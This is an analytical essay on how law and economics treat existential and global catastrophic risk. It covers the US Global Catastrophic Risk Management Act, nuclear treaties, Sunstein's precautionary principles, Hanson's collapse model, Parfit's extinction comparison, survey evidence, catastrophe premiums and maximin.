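The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. The U.S. Code now defines existential risk only as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale.

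Under these definitions, the plague that kills 99 per cent is a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. The tyranny is not an existential risk, though officials might accept that it would set civilisation back. Neither definition contains a number, and "significantly" is as open to judgement as "significant" is in the treaties.

The Act also defines a joint term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", without mentioning extinction. The bill that four senators introduced in June 2022, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), applied the term to threats that could "lead to human extinction", but Congress dropped those words. In the final text, a threat qualifies if it may result in "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", and the statute that defines critical infrastructure covers systems vital to the United States.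 Read literally, the definition would include an attack that wrecked the American power grid, even if no other country lost power. The examples Congress gave are much larger, and include nuclear war, asteroids and the supervolcanoes that Posner's list leaves out.

The main duty under the Act is to report. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to send Congress an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk within a year, and must send another every ten years. Each assessment must contain:

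- experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately;
- a list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years;
- an account of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk, and how to overcome it.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND, a research organisation, wrote the first assessment. It appeared in autumn 2024, after the December 2023 deadline.

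The Secretary must also update federal emergency plans with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a "catastrophic incident", and the head of the federal emergency agency must then test the strategy in an exercise. This threshold is far lower than human extinction, since an incident qualifies if it causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations or severe disruption "in an area". A hurricane that emptied a large city could be enough. Congress had an obvious reason not to require extinction here, because a relief plan can only help survivors.

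As a result, none of these duties depends on existential risk alone. If Congress deleted the term, the Secretary would still have to plan for catastrophic incidents and assess global catastrophic risk, which includes nearly every event that might lead to extinction. The duties fall on federal officials and don't require companies or laboratories to do anything differently. The main effect of separating the two kinds of risk is that the people who write the report have to consider whether anyone would survive.

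### Human survival in the nuclear treaties

As in the other weapons treaties, states refer to the fate of humanity in the preambles of the nuclear treaties, not in the articles. The preamble to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons mentions "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". In the 2017 prohibition treaty, states go further and say that the consequences of nuclear weapons "pose grave implications for human survival".

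Article II of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring any, so a single bomb would be a breach. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A state that refused to negotiate would breach that duty even if its arsenal were too small to endanger humanity.

A preamble still has some legal effect, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes it part of the context for interpreting a treaty's articles. If two parties to the prohibition treaty disagreed about whether selling a certain pump counts as helping another state to build a bomb, the preamble's concern for human survival would be a reason to read the ban on assistance broadly. But a state can breach only the articles, not the preamble. In 1966 the International Court of Justice said that the preamble to the UN Charter supplies a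 moral and political basis for the Charter's rules, and that such considerations are not themselves rules of law.

Moving the survival language into the articles could even weaken these treaties, because a government could then argue that one bomb, or ten, did not threaten human survival.

The Court considered both human survival and the survival of states in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It said that these weapons "have the potential to destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", and that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict. Yet it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when "the very survival of a State" was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court thus left open a possible exception for the survival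 of a single state, despite the danger to all civilisation. In its 2025 climate opinion, it likewise called the problem "existential" without making that word a threshold.

### The case for a separate legal category

The strongest legal argument for treating extinction separately is that much of the law works after harm has happened. This argument does not rely on the moral claim that extinction is uniquely bad. Victims sue, insurers pay, courts work out what a vague standard required, and regulators tighten the rules after each crash. The law librarian John William Draper (2016), in *Human Survival, Risk, and Law*, points out that insurance could not make good the losses if the survival of the species were at stake. Nor could anyone learn from the mistake. All the protection would have to come beforehand, so rules that are adequate for airliners may be inadequate for extinction risks.

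Draper proposes that governments replace cost-benefit analysis with two tests for significant risks to human survival. The safety test requires them to reduce the risk until it is insignificant. If that would restrict freedom too much, the feasibility test requires them to reduce it as far as technology and the economy allow. In a laboratory that alters dangerous viruses, for example, the safety test might mean ending the most hazardous experiments, while the feasibility test might allow them to continue with the best containment the laboratory could afford.

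He adds that even a 0.1 per cent annual risk of global collapse would justify spending significant resources on prevention. Small annual risks add up. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one collapse in a century would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent,

and over a thousand years it would be about 63 per cent.

The argument about compensation is a good one, but it applies to harms short of extinction too. A plague that killed 99 per cent of humanity would also leave no working insurers and few courts. The damage from much smaller accidents can exceed what anyone can pay, which is one reason American law limits liability for a nuclear power accident to about $16 billion. Draper himself writes about "human extinction or collapse", and his concerns include pollution and overconsumption. His reasoning supports a category for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims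 or repair the damage, with a threshold well below extinction.

### Judging a harm that has never happened

One objection to these definitions is that courts cannot use a category when nothing in it has ever occurred. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, explains that human extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have no precedent, which creates deep uncertainty. Judges can usually compare an accident with earlier ones, but Joseph St. Cyr, in a 2006 review of Posner's book, observes that legal institutions have little familiarity with disasters that happen so rarely. Weitzman argues more formally that no one can estimate the probability of the most extreme disasters accurately enough from experience alone.

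A dispute about particle accelerators shows the kind of evidence a judge would have to weigh. Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until the Earth was a sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this almost impossible. According to Parson, a team at the European laboratory CERN put the probability at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, while Brookhaven's team put its main upper limit at 1 in 500,000.

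The world then had about six billion people, so the upper limits on expected loss were about 12 and 12,000 deaths a year. A judge who could not follow the physics would have had little basis for choosing between them. Later research strengthened the case that the accident cannot happen.

In 2008, opponents of CERN's much larger collider sued in Hawaii to stop it. A US appeals court rejected the case in 2010 without ruling on the physics. It held that speculative fear of future harm does not entitle anyone to sue, and that the US government did not control the collider. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a similar complaint the same year. It held that the complainant had to give a coherent account of how the alleged harm might come about, even when that harm was the destruction of the Earth. This is close to Resnik's requirement that a threat be plausible.

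These cases support the objection where judges must assess an extinction risk without help from a legislature. The objection applies less to legislators and agencies, who can choose something easier to measure. Parson notes that asteroid impacts are the only one of Posner's four dangers whose probabilities scientists can estimate objectively, by tracking the objects and studying past impacts on the Earth and Moon. In 2005 Congress set NASA the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across.

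Astronomers can apply that threshold without estimating how many people an impact would kill. An asteroid of that size would destroy a city or a region, but one that could kill everybody would have to be roughly 10 kilometres across. Congress chose a diameter about one-seventieth of that, so the search includes objects too small to threaten human survival.

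## Whether harm grows faster than the number of deaths

If a million deaths are exactly a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths, a regulator who adds up expected deaths gives the larger disaster its full weight, and there is no number at which harm changes in kind. Legislators might still want a threshold for practical reasons, but they would have no basis in the harm itself for setting it at fifty deaths rather than 200,000.

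A simple model of the alternatives sets the badness of an event that kills d people equal to dᵞ, where the exponent γ (gamma) determines how fast harm grows with the number of deaths.

| Value of γ | How much worse a million deaths are than a thousand |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | About 330 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | About 4,000 times |

If γ is above 1, the chemical plant is worse than the delivery fleet even though each kills ten people in an average year. But a γ above 1 does not by itself justify a threshold. If γ is 1.2, doubling the number of deaths makes an event about 2.3 times as bad, whether the toll rises from 100 to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000. Anyone who defends a particular threshold on the basis of the harm itself has to show that something changes at about that number of deaths.

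### What survivors lose

Sunstein thinks harm grows faster than the number of deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reports his view that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. After 200 deaths, the country's hospitals, courts and farms keep running. After 200 million, many of them would fail, and the survivors would lose their incomes, their medical care and most of the people they knew. These secondary losses would add to the harm of the deaths themselves.

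Sunstein's evidence comes from a much smaller disaster. In February 1972 a coal company's dam collapsed above Buffalo Creek, a West Virginia valley with about 5,000 residents. The flood killed about 120 people and left most of the others homeless. The authorities housed survivors in trailer camps, often far from their old neighbours, and many suffered for years from anxiety and the loss of their community.

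The Buffalo Creek flood shows that survivors can lose much more than a count of the dead suggests. It does not support a threshold of hundreds of thousands of deaths, because the extra loss followed a death toll about 1/1,700 of Sunstein's minimum. It also suggests that secondary losses depend less on the total number of deaths than on how much of a community is gone. If 120 people from all over Chicago died in a train crash, their families would grieve, but no neighbourhood would disappear. A hundred floods like Buffalo Creek, each in a different valley, might well cause more secondary losses than a single heatwave that killed 12,000 people across a country.

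Secondary losses can even shrink when people die together. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect, though nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one dies and three are bereaved. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that nobody dies and a one-in-four chance that they all do. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but Schelling thought they should fly together because this nearly eliminates the chance of bereavement.

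By contrast, the US President and Vice President have a reason to fly separately, since a crash that killed both would leave the government without its two most senior leaders. Whether deaths are worse when they happen in a single event therefore depends on what the survivors need from the people who died.

### Surveys of attitudes to catastrophe

Sunstein also asked 176 law students to compare two problems. One carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, and the other a one-in-ten chance of killing 2,000. The expected loss is the same:

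200,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 deaths.

The larger disaster would kill 100,000 times as many people as the smaller one, although one sentence in Sunstein's article gives the ratio as 1,000. The students' answers split 41, 36 and 22 per cent, so most of them did not share Sunstein's view that the larger disaster should come first.

Other surveys give his view even less support. Rheinberger and Treich call people "catastrophe averse" if, between two options with the same expected number of deaths, they prefer the one in which deaths are less concentrated in a few terrible outcomes. People with the opposite preference are "catastrophe accepting". Of the 19 results in their 2017 review, 13 (including Sunstein's survey) point to acceptance, three point to aversion, and three are mixed.

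In one of the studies, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. Twenty per cent thought the single accident was worse, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were. In a Swedish study of road safety, members of the public preferred preventing frequent accidents that kill one person to preventing rare ones that kill many, but public administrators had no clear preference. The exponent of 0.84 in the table above also comes from a study of road accidents. By contrast, a study of power generation found aversion to nuclear accidents, perhaps because people dread them and have little control over them.

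These answers are weak evidence about how harm grows. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and only Sunstein's included a disaster above his own threshold. All the choices were hypothetical, and the wording mattered a great deal. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. When the results were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, but 78 per cent chose the gamble when the same results were described as deaths.

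People may also care more about fairness than about the size of the disaster. In another study, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. An equal split would give everyone a 10 per cent chance of dying, while an unequal one would give half the islanders a 5 per cent chance and the other half 15 per cent. Ten people would die on average under either plan, and all but one participant chose the equal split. That choice counts as catastrophe accepting because it makes very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely, but it's doubtful that anyone chose it for that reason.

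Another explanation is that people feel each additional death less as the total rises, which psychologists call numbing. If numbing explains the results, a person who treats 1,000 deaths as less than ten times as bad as 100 is misjudging the harm, and Sunstein could say the surveys only show the neglect he complains about. But he could not then cite public attitudes in support of his view, and would need evidence about what large disasters do to societies.

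### Hanson's model of social collapse

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson describes how such damage might spread. A modern economy depends on many specialised systems, including electricity, water, food and transport, and if one of them fails for long enough, it can bring down the others. People also cooperate less in a severe crisis, because they care less about their future reputation. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one to save his own life. Thieves then expect to go unpunished, and others stop investing in anything a thief could take.

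Hanson combines this with statistics on the size of disasters. For many types, the chance of an event with severity S greater than some level s roughly follows a power law,

P(S > s) = k × s⁻ᵅ,

where k is a constant and α (alpha) determines how quickly large events become rare. He takes α to be about 0.41 for deaths in war and 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. At 0.41, wars that kill more than ten million people are about 39 per cent as frequent as wars that kill more than one million. They are less frequent, but each kills so many more people that every tenfold step up in size adds nearly four times as many expected deaths as the step before. For terrorism, each step adds only about 40 per cent as many.

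This is a reason to concentrate on the largest wars even if γ is exactly 1. Expected loss already accounts for how often large wars occur and how many people they kill, so a regulator who relied on Hanson's figures would need a separate argument for giving size extra weight.

The evidence for collapse comes from comparing different measures of the same kind of disaster. The energy released by earthquakes has an α of about 1, while the deaths they cause have an α of 0.41, so deaths rise faster than energy as earthquakes get larger. Hanson says this may reflect social collapse but doesn't have to. Larger earthquakes might reach a greater number of badly built houses, for example.

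His figures for the worst disasters are more speculative, and he calls the analysis "very crude". In his main example, at the edge of extinction, only one in fifty of those who survive the initial event also survives the collapse that follows. He assumes that 100 people living close together could eventually rebuild the population, because groups of about 70 seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. The chance that fewer than 100 people remain is about one in 500,000 a year if people differ greatly in their ability to survive, and about one in 1,000 a year if they hardly differ. The assumption about how much people differ therefore changes the result by a factor of 500, and nobody has been able to test it at that scale.

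The Black Death does not fit the model. It killed about a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, yet kingdoms and courts survived, and in England the wages of surviving labourers rose. Hanson could reply that most Europeans then lived close to where their food grew, and that a modern city that lost a third of its power engineers and lorry drivers might do worse.

Even if Hanson is right, his model mainly shows that deaths can grow faster than the initial damage, not that each death becomes worse. If an attack on the power grid kills 1,000 people directly and 50,000 more die because hospitals and water pumps fail, a regulator can count 51,000 deaths and still weigh them equally. A γ above 1 is needed only for losses that a complete count of deaths leaves out, such as the ruined lives of the survivors at Buffalo Creek.

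### Parfit's comparison

Losses to survivors cannot explain why extinction would be uniquely bad, since there would be no survivors. The usual argument for a break at extinction concerns the people who would otherwise have lived later. The philosopher Derek Parfit put it forward in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population;
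3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Nearly everyone agrees that a war that kills 99 per cent of people is worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was much greater, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and humanity might last for an extremely long time, which would be impossible if everyone died.

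With today's population, the smaller war would kill about 8.2 billion people and extinction 83 million more, so the first difference is 99 times as large if only deaths count. If humanity would recover from the smaller war, Parfit is right only if

w × F > 8.13 billion,

where F is the number of future lives that extinction would prevent, and w is the badness of losing one of them compared with one death today. Bostrom has suggested at least 10¹⁶ future lives as a conservative estimate. If he is right, w need only be about one in a million.

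### Experiments on extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how people judge Parfit's comparison. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left the type of catastrophe unspecified, and had the smaller catastrophe kill 80 per cent of people, to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

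In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also put two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
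|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. The British results suggest that people react this way because they focus on the immediate suffering. When the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe caused sterility and nobody died immediately, participants paid less attention to that suffering and more of them found extinction uniquely bad. The sterility version had a weaker effect on the Americans, and the difference from the basic version was not statistically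 significant.

The happy-future version had the largest effect, but it changed several facts at once. Participants were told that the future would be long and much better than the present, and that humanity would certainly recover if 80 per cent died. The basic version included none of this. Someone could therefore answer the two versions differently without changing any moral view.

More recent surveys show that people who think extinction would be bad may not put its prevention first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 to 70 per cent of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample said extinction within the next century would be bad. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. When 251 Americans ranked eight social priorities, preventing extinction came sixth on average,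 behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a city of one million people. Answering that question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but it did not change how people divided resources between extinction and other problems. Their priorities seem to depend on more than probability and scale.

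### Posner's price for extinction

Posner gave future lives a place in his valuation of extinction, but a small one. Parson sets out his calculation. Posner doubled the six billion people then alive to account for future lives not lived, and valued each life at $50,000:

6 billion × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion.

The doubling means that all future generations together count for as much as the people alive today. To value each life, economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, the sum regulators use for one expected death avoided, based on how much money people accept to take small risks or pay to avoid them. Posner accepted the usual figure of a few million dollars for people in rich countries, but cut it about a hundredfold for risks with a probability below one in a million.

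As a result, larger disasters can cost less than smaller ones. For an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, which is more probable than one that would cause extinction, Posner used $2 million per life and got $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction. In his 2005 talk, according to Reason, he counted $7 million per life for the plague that kills 100 million Americans and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The total was $1 quadrillion, which is also more than his figure for extinction.

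Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. Posner pointed out that studies of what people pay to avoid danger do not cover such tiny risks. Parson replies that they hardly could, since people would pay only a few dollars or less, and that the lack of data is not evidence for a lower value. Posner also argued that people ignore small risks, but they often overestimate risks that are unfamiliar or dreaded. Finally, Posner noted that the value people put on their lives changes when risks become large. In the standard theory, though, that value becomes constant once the risk falls below about one in a thousand.

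If Posner had used $2 million per life throughout, extinction would have cost $24 quadrillion, eight times as much as the smaller asteroid impact, because four times as many people would die and he doubled the total to account for the future. Parson notes that Posner used the reduced value only to get a lower bound, so correcting it would strengthen Posner's case for doing more about asteroids. The $600 trillion figure is still a poor guide to how bad extinction would be compared with other disasters. A critic in Mises Daily objected to putting any price on extinction.

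### Replies to the argument from future lives

Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these "person-affecting" views, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but nobody is harmed by never being born. This makes w zero in the formula above, so the war that kills everyone is only slightly worse than the war that kills 99 per cent. The rival "total" view adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so a happy life that never happens is a loss.

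In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh favours giving future lives some weight. He finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value. The public seems less sure. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

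Giving future lives great weight also has consequences that many people would reject. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* points out that one prominent argument of this kind implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth as much as saving ten billion lives, more than the present population. Someone who thinks that no government should ask for such sacrifices can treat this implication as evidence against giving future lives so much weight, or can accept the weight and deny that people must always produce the best total outcome.

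A second reply is that future well-being should count for less the further away it is. Economists commonly discount future income by 3 to 5 per cent a year. If a society also discounted lives at 5 per cent, and the number of people and their quality of life stayed constant, less than 9 per cent of the total value would lie more than fifty years ahead. Most of the loss from extinction would then fall on people who are alive now or would have been born soon. The Australian Treasury rejects this use of discounting because it makes one life today worth more than eight billion lives five hundred years from now. Income is different because people can invest money and are likely to be richer later.

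The third doubt is whether the future will be long. The lecture cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century. If all of that risk were extinction and it never fell, humanity could expect to last about another 550 years. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that means roughly 70 billion future lives instead of 10¹⁶. Parfit's conclusion would then hold only if w, the weight of a future life relative to a death today, were more than about one ninth, so it would not hold if w were one in a million.

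The future might also be bad. In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, people who expected a better future were more likely to consider extinction very bad, though on average participants expected the future to be about as good as the present. The lecture discusses the argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish. Human survival could be good for these animals if people learn to reduce their suffering, but someone who expects humans to increase it might conclude that human survival would be bad for them.

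### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test Sunstein's claim about secondary losses by following the survivors of many disasters for years and comparing their incomes, health and death rates. They would need to record both the number of deaths and the share of each community that died. If losses per death rose sharply once a disaster killed, for example, a tenth of a region's population, that would be a factual reason to put a threshold near that share. If losses per death rose gradually, or had already risen in disasters the size of Buffalo Creek, a high threshold would need some other justification.

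Such studies would be much less useful for understanding the gap between 99 and 100 per cent, because no recorded disaster has come close to either figure. Engineers could still learn how long cities can feed people without electricity, and biologists could improve on Hanson's guess that 100 people are enough. Better estimates of the risks that would remain after a recovery would help to show how long humanity is likely to last.

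No such study can determine whether a life that never begins is a loss, or whether well-being matters less because it comes later. Surveys can show what people believe about these questions and how much their answers depend on the facts they assume, but a majority may be wrong about a moral question.

Legislators can agree that extinction is worth preventing without settling whether harm grows faster than the number of deaths. Leigh cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which large spending on reducing existential risk from AI makes sense even if future generations are given no weight, because so many living people would die. A legislator who holds a person-affecting view therefore has good reason to prevent extinction, but little reason to give it a legal category separate from that of a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity.

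## What extra precaution the threshold calls for

Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* sets out three versions of a precautionary principle for officials facing a possible catastrophe. In the weakest, officials take full account of a catastrophe's expected loss. In the next, they spend more on precautions than the expected loss alone would justify. In the strongest, for cases where nobody knows the probabilities, they consider maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

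### Counting the expected loss properly

Sunstein illustrates the weakest version with three problems, valuing each expected death at $6 million.

| Problem | Expected deaths | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 200 | $1.2 billion |
| A 50 per cent chance of 400 deaths | 200 | $1.2 billion |
| The certainty of 200 deaths | 200 | $1.2 billion |

A government that follows this version should be willing to spend up to $1.2 billion to eliminate any one of these problems. It needs no threshold, because officials do the same multiplication for 400 deaths as for 200 million.

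Sunstein doubts that governments follow this advice. In his companion article, he argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. He adds that politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to bear the burden of precautions now and the benefits would come much later. A president who ignores the certain loss of 200 lives will have to answer for those deaths. One who ignores the one-in-a-million danger will almost certainly face no blame, and one who spends $1.2 billion on it will almost certainly have no visible benefit to point to.

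A threshold could still be used to make sure that officials assess the most serious risks. For example, a law could require them to calculate the expected loss whenever a credible worst case exceeds 10,000 deaths. The threshold would not change the result of that calculation.

### Paying a catastrophe premium

Sunstein's second version adds a catastrophe premium, which means spending more to prevent a very large loss than the expected loss justifies. Homeowners make a similar choice when they buy fire insurance. On average they pay more than they get back, because the insurer has costs and wants a profit, but most people prefer this to a small chance of ruin. Sunstein's main justification for the premium is that a huge disaster would also harm the survivors, though the evidence is mixed on whether this harm grows faster than the number of deaths.

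With a premium of 50 per cent, a government would spend up to $1.8 billion on the one-in-a-million problem but only $1.2 billion on each of the others. Somebody therefore has to decide which problems qualify for the premium, and a threshold is the simplest way to do it.

At $6 million a life, the government could instead spend the extra $600 million on preventing 100 other deaths. The premium therefore makes sense only if preventing the catastrophe has further benefits worth at least as much as those 100 lives.

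### The jump at the threshold

Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 100,000 deaths and the premium at 50 per cent. One chemical plant has a one-in-900 chance of an accident that kills 90,000 people, and another has a one-in-1,500 chance of an accident that kills 150,000:

90,000 ÷ 900 = 150,000 ÷ 1,500 = 100 expected deaths.

The expected loss is $600 million in both cases. But only the second plant qualifies for the premium, so the government would spend up to $900 million to remove the danger there and up to $600 million to remove it at the first.

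A fixed premium also makes small differences in an estimate very expensive. If engineers raise their estimate of the worst case from 99,000 deaths to 101,000, and the expected loss stays the same, the justified spending rises by $300 million. A company that has to pay for the precautions would have a strong reason to dispute the figures. It would also have a reason to store slightly less of the chemical, which is a benefit, but it would save far more by reducing the worst case from 101,000 deaths to 99,000 than from 99,000 to 50,000.

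The jump can even lead the government to spend more on a danger with a lower expected loss. A third plant with a one-in-1,500 chance of killing 105,000 people has an expected loss of 70 deaths, or $420 million. With the premium, the government would spend up to $630 million on it, which is more than it would spend on the first plant, even though the first plant's expected loss is 30 deaths higher.

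A sliding premium removes the jump. The legislature could set it at nothing for a worst case of 1,000 deaths and add 25 percentage points each time the number of deaths rises tenfold:

premium = 25% × log₁₀(deaths ÷ 1,000).

The table compares the two methods for four dangers, each with an expected loss of 100 deaths.

| Worst case | Probability | Spending with a fixed 50% premium | Spending with the sliding premium |
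|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 deaths | 1 in 900 | $600 million | $893 million |
| 99,000 deaths | 1 in 990 | $600 million | $899 million |
| 101,000 deaths | 1 in 1,010 | $900 million | $901 million |
| 150,000 deaths | 1 in 1,500 | $900 million | $926 million |

The legislature still has to choose where the sliding scale begins and how steep it is, with no more evidence than it has for choosing a fixed threshold. But an error of a few per cent in the estimated death toll no longer costs $300 million.

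Sliding scales suit budgets better than legal duties, many of which either apply or don't, such as the duty to get a permit for a plant. Legislators can approximate a scale with several steps, as aviation regulators do with their classes of failure, and can also vary the evidence they require. Under a general formula by Alan Randall, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, society should use a remedy more potent than R if there is evidence stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T. Randall would accept weaker evidence and a less serious threat for a remedy likely to produce more information. A government could therefore require monitoring on the basis of a few worrying experiments but would need a much better case for a ban.

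### Maximin and Harsanyi's objection

Officials who cannot assign probabilities cannot calculate an expected loss, so they have no figure to add a premium to. For these cases, Sunstein's third version has them consider maximin. His 2024 article quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows how likely these outcomes are, most people would follow maximin and choose B.

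The rule needs a threshold because some worst outcomes are too mild to matter. Sunstein imagines a new technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin favours a ban because it guarantees that society loses nothing, but few people would give up a possible $2 billion a year to avoid a possible $10 million loss. The philosopher Martin Peterson put a threshold into a rule of this kind. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, officials remove any option that has any chance of an outcome worse than some constant *c*, then choose among the rest by other means. For a catastrophe principle, *c* might be the loss of 200,000 lives.

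The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin absurd as a general rule. In a 1975 article on John Rawls's theory of justice, which relies on maximin, he argued that people who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Sunstein replies that every option has a worst case. Someone who refuses to cross the street might fail to reach a doctor in time and die at home, so maximin does not tell people to stay on the pavement.

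The reply answers Harsanyi's example, but if death is the worst outcome of both crossing and staying, maximin gives no reason to prefer either. People cross anyway because they know that a fatal accident is very unlikely, which maximin does not take into account. The example is therefore a good argument against using maximin when people know the probabilities, but it does not settle what they should do when the probabilities are unknown.

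Other economists objected that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection for cases of complete uncertainty, because following maximin when the chance of disaster cannot be estimated does not mean refusing a chance known to be tiny. He concedes that the objection works if officials know that the probability of a terrible outcome is between, for example, 0.02 and 0.05 per cent. Maximin would then require them to ignore their knowledge that the danger is remote.

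Milton Friedman went further and denied that uncertainty differs from risk, arguing that people's choices imply they assign a probability to everything. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this does not mean that the dogs know the real probabilities.

He takes more seriously the objection that complete uncertainty is rare, since officials usually know at least a range of probabilities. Suppose a disaster would kill 300,000 people and has a probability between 1 and 5 per cent. The expected loss is then between 3,000 and 15,000 deaths, or between $18 billion and $90 billion at $6 million a life. A precaution that removes the danger for $10 billion is worth buying at any probability in that range. One that costs $200 billion is not, unless there is a large catastrophe premium. Officials need a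 further rule only when the cost falls between $18 billion and $90 billion.

### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner defends maximin by limiting it. He took three conditions from Rawls and added a fourth:

- Nobody has reliable information about the probabilities.
- The people deciding care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
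- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The third condition sets a threshold of magnitude in words, much like the treaties' "serious", and the fourth excludes imagined disasters. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner thinks his principle fits everyday decisions such as buying insurance. He also thinks it fits climate change, because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the effects of warming may be catastrophic, and the world economy can afford to stabilise emissions.

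The second condition matters most, and Sunstein objects to relying on it. If a precaution costs almost nothing, he says, the conclusion is trivial, because anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. If it costs a great deal, the condition isn't met. He doubts that governments can care little about the cost of cutting emissions as fast as maximin would require, since energy prices would rise sharply and push people into poverty and unemployment. For AI, he expects that eliminating every worst case would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

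Gardiner's principle is useful in some cases between these extremes, because people often neglect precautions that have a small cost. A laboratory that works on dangerous viruses might move from a city centre to an island for a few million dollars and lose only some convenience. For a whole technology with large benefits, the second condition will usually fail unless officials can find a precaution that removes the worst outcomes and keeps most of the gains.

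One defence of the condition is that some losses are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads "caring little for gains" this way. The claim is most plausible for human extinction, but it is hard to defend for a threshold of 200,000 deaths, since societies accept road traffic that kills more than a million people worldwide every year in exchange for cheap and convenient travel.

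### When the precaution could be catastrophic

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* discusses an objection by the philosopher Neil Manson, who compares precaution against any possible catastrophe to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. His critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe only to protect themselves. Manson argues similarly that any precautionary measure might itself be catastrophic, so a principle based on the mere possibility of catastrophe recommends both taking the measure and avoiding it.

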